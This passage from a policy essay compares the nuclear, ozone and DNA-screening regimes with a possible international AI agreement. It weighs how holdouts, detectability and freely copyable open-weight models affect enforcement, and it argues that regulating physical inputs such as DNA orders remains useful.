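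The bombing of Iran's inspected nuclear sites bears on proposals to enforce an AI agreement by force. Iran belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found it in breach of its obligations, and Israel, one of its attackers, did not belong. A government that sees inspected sites bombed may decide that inspections only help its enemies choose targets. If an AI agreement relied on declared data centres, its members would need to be convinced that declaring a data centre made it safer.

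The treaty has also survived despite having countries outside it, partly because a bomb does no direct harm until somebody uses it, and a country that does so can expect retaliation. The threat of retaliation doesn't protect against a criminal who can't be traced or an AI system that its developer can't control.

### Voluntary screening of DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and somebody could order the genes of a dangerous virus in the same way. In 2009 several suppliers therefore founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium has long said that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making DNA to order.

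That share of production is a poor guide to the remaining danger, because a customer with bad intentions can choose the supplier. A random pick would lead to a screening company four times in five, but a customer who asked around first might avoid them entirely. Screening by most of the industry still stops careless and impulsive customers, and it forces others to search harder for a supplier, which gives the police more chances to notice them.

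Members have complained for years that non-members undercut them. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones, so software flags some harmless orders, and a trained biologist has to look at each flagged order. The cost of that work doesn't fall with the price of DNA. Suppose a company makes $20 on an order before screening, which costs an average of $5. If competition cuts the $20 to $10, screening takes half of it instead of a quarter, while a competitor that doesn't screen keeps the full $10 and ships sooner.

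The consortium can do almost nothing about this, because it can't fine anyone and outsiders don't need its members' products or permission. Its members also have an incentive to spend as little on screening as the rules allow. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six suppliers, including consortium members, sent them. Raising coverage from 80% to 100% would not have fixed the members' own screening.

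Governments have tried to bring in holdouts through their customers. Executive Order 14110, which also made AI developers report large training runs, led to a 2024 framework under which federally funded scientists would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. A supplier that refused would have lost a large group of American customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan nevertheless called for the same condition on federal funding, and for enforcing it rather than relying on suppliers' own assurances.

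Compulsory screening would cover private customers as well. The European Commission proposed it in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments. In the United States, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for suppliers. Both measures have support from companies that already screen, since a law would impose the same cost on their rivals.

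Of the four cases, this one most resembles frontier AI today. Careful companies pay to follow voluntary rules and lose customers as a result, and the customers who most need checking are the most likely to leave. The case also suggests that leading AI developers might support a binding law for commercial reasons, as long as it also bound their competitors. The timing is less encouraging, because suppliers had been screening voluntarily for about 15 years before the United States and the EU made serious attempts to require it.

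### What outsiders can hide, need and destroy

The cases differ in three ways that affect how many holdouts an agreement can survive.

| Activity | Can others see it? | Do outsiders need the members? | Can one outsider undo the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and using CFCs | Yes, in air samples, though with a delay | Yes, for chemicals and export markets | No, unless it is very large |
| Testing nuclear weapons | Yes, except for very small explosions | Very little | Perhaps, if others respond with their own tests |
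| Building nuclear weapons | Often, but some programmes stayed hidden for years | Yes at first, less once they have their own industry | Perhaps, if neighbours arm too |
| Selling DNA without screening | Hardly, unless someone places a test order | Very little | Yes, for a buyer who knows where to go |
| Training a frontier model | The data centre yes, its purpose often not | Yes for chips, though China less each year | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough |
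| Running a downloaded model | Hardly at all | No | Yes, if one misuse is enough for a catastrophe |

Only the ozone agreement has a broadly favourable answer in every column. Even its members cheated, but scientists detected it. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The ozone layer could absorb a few years of extra pollution.

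An agreement can fail even when violations are easy to detect. Nuclear tests, except very small ones, are the easiest of these activities to detect, yet the test ban is the only one of the three treaties that has never taken effect. Monitoring lets countries trust one another's restraint, but it doesn't give a holdout a reason to join. Trade limits and supplier controls did, and they worked best on countries that had not yet built what they needed. This suggests imposing chip controls before an outsider has its own factories.

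Four cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most, and all four are arrangements that made it past negotiations. Including agreements that collapsed during negotiations, like the proposed inspection system for biological weapons, would make the record look worse.

### Files that can be copied

Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes rare equipment that members can withhold. The comparison breaks once somebody publishes the finished model.

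A factory outside the Montreal Protocol had to make every tonne of CFCs it sold, so a country with 1% of CFC production could supply about 1% of the market. Each tonne also had to be shipped across a border, where an inspector might stop it. A developer outside an AI regime has to train its model only once and can then copy it, so even with 1% of the world's computing power it could supply everyone who had the machines to run the model. The 750 billion parameters of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, for example, take up 750 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. They would fit on a portable drive, and a gigabit internet connection could copy them in 100 minutes.

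Copying also limits what is gained when a holdout joins. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, which ended the danger from those weapons. When China and India joined the Montreal Protocol, they could still avoid producing most of the ozone-depleting chemicals they would otherwise have made. An open-weight developer that accepts a licence can agree to be careful with future models, but it can't recall copies of those it has already released. Patience with holdouts served the ozone agreement well, but it is riskier for AI if each year outside adds another such model.

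Nuclear secrets spread too, through a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan that sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But even a buyer with perfect drawings still had to build the machines and feed them uranium, which took years and left traces. The genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are also public, but DNA suppliers guard the step of turning a sequence into a molecule. By contrast, a published AI model is a finished product that only needs to be run on a computer.

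Some misuses of AI, unlike attacks on software, require physical materials whose suppliers a government can regulate. A group that used an unlicensed model to design a pathogen would still need the DNA, and a supplier that screened orders properly could refuse to sell it without knowing which model the group had used. A government can require DNA suppliers in its own country to screen orders even if it can't reach the developers outside its AI regime.
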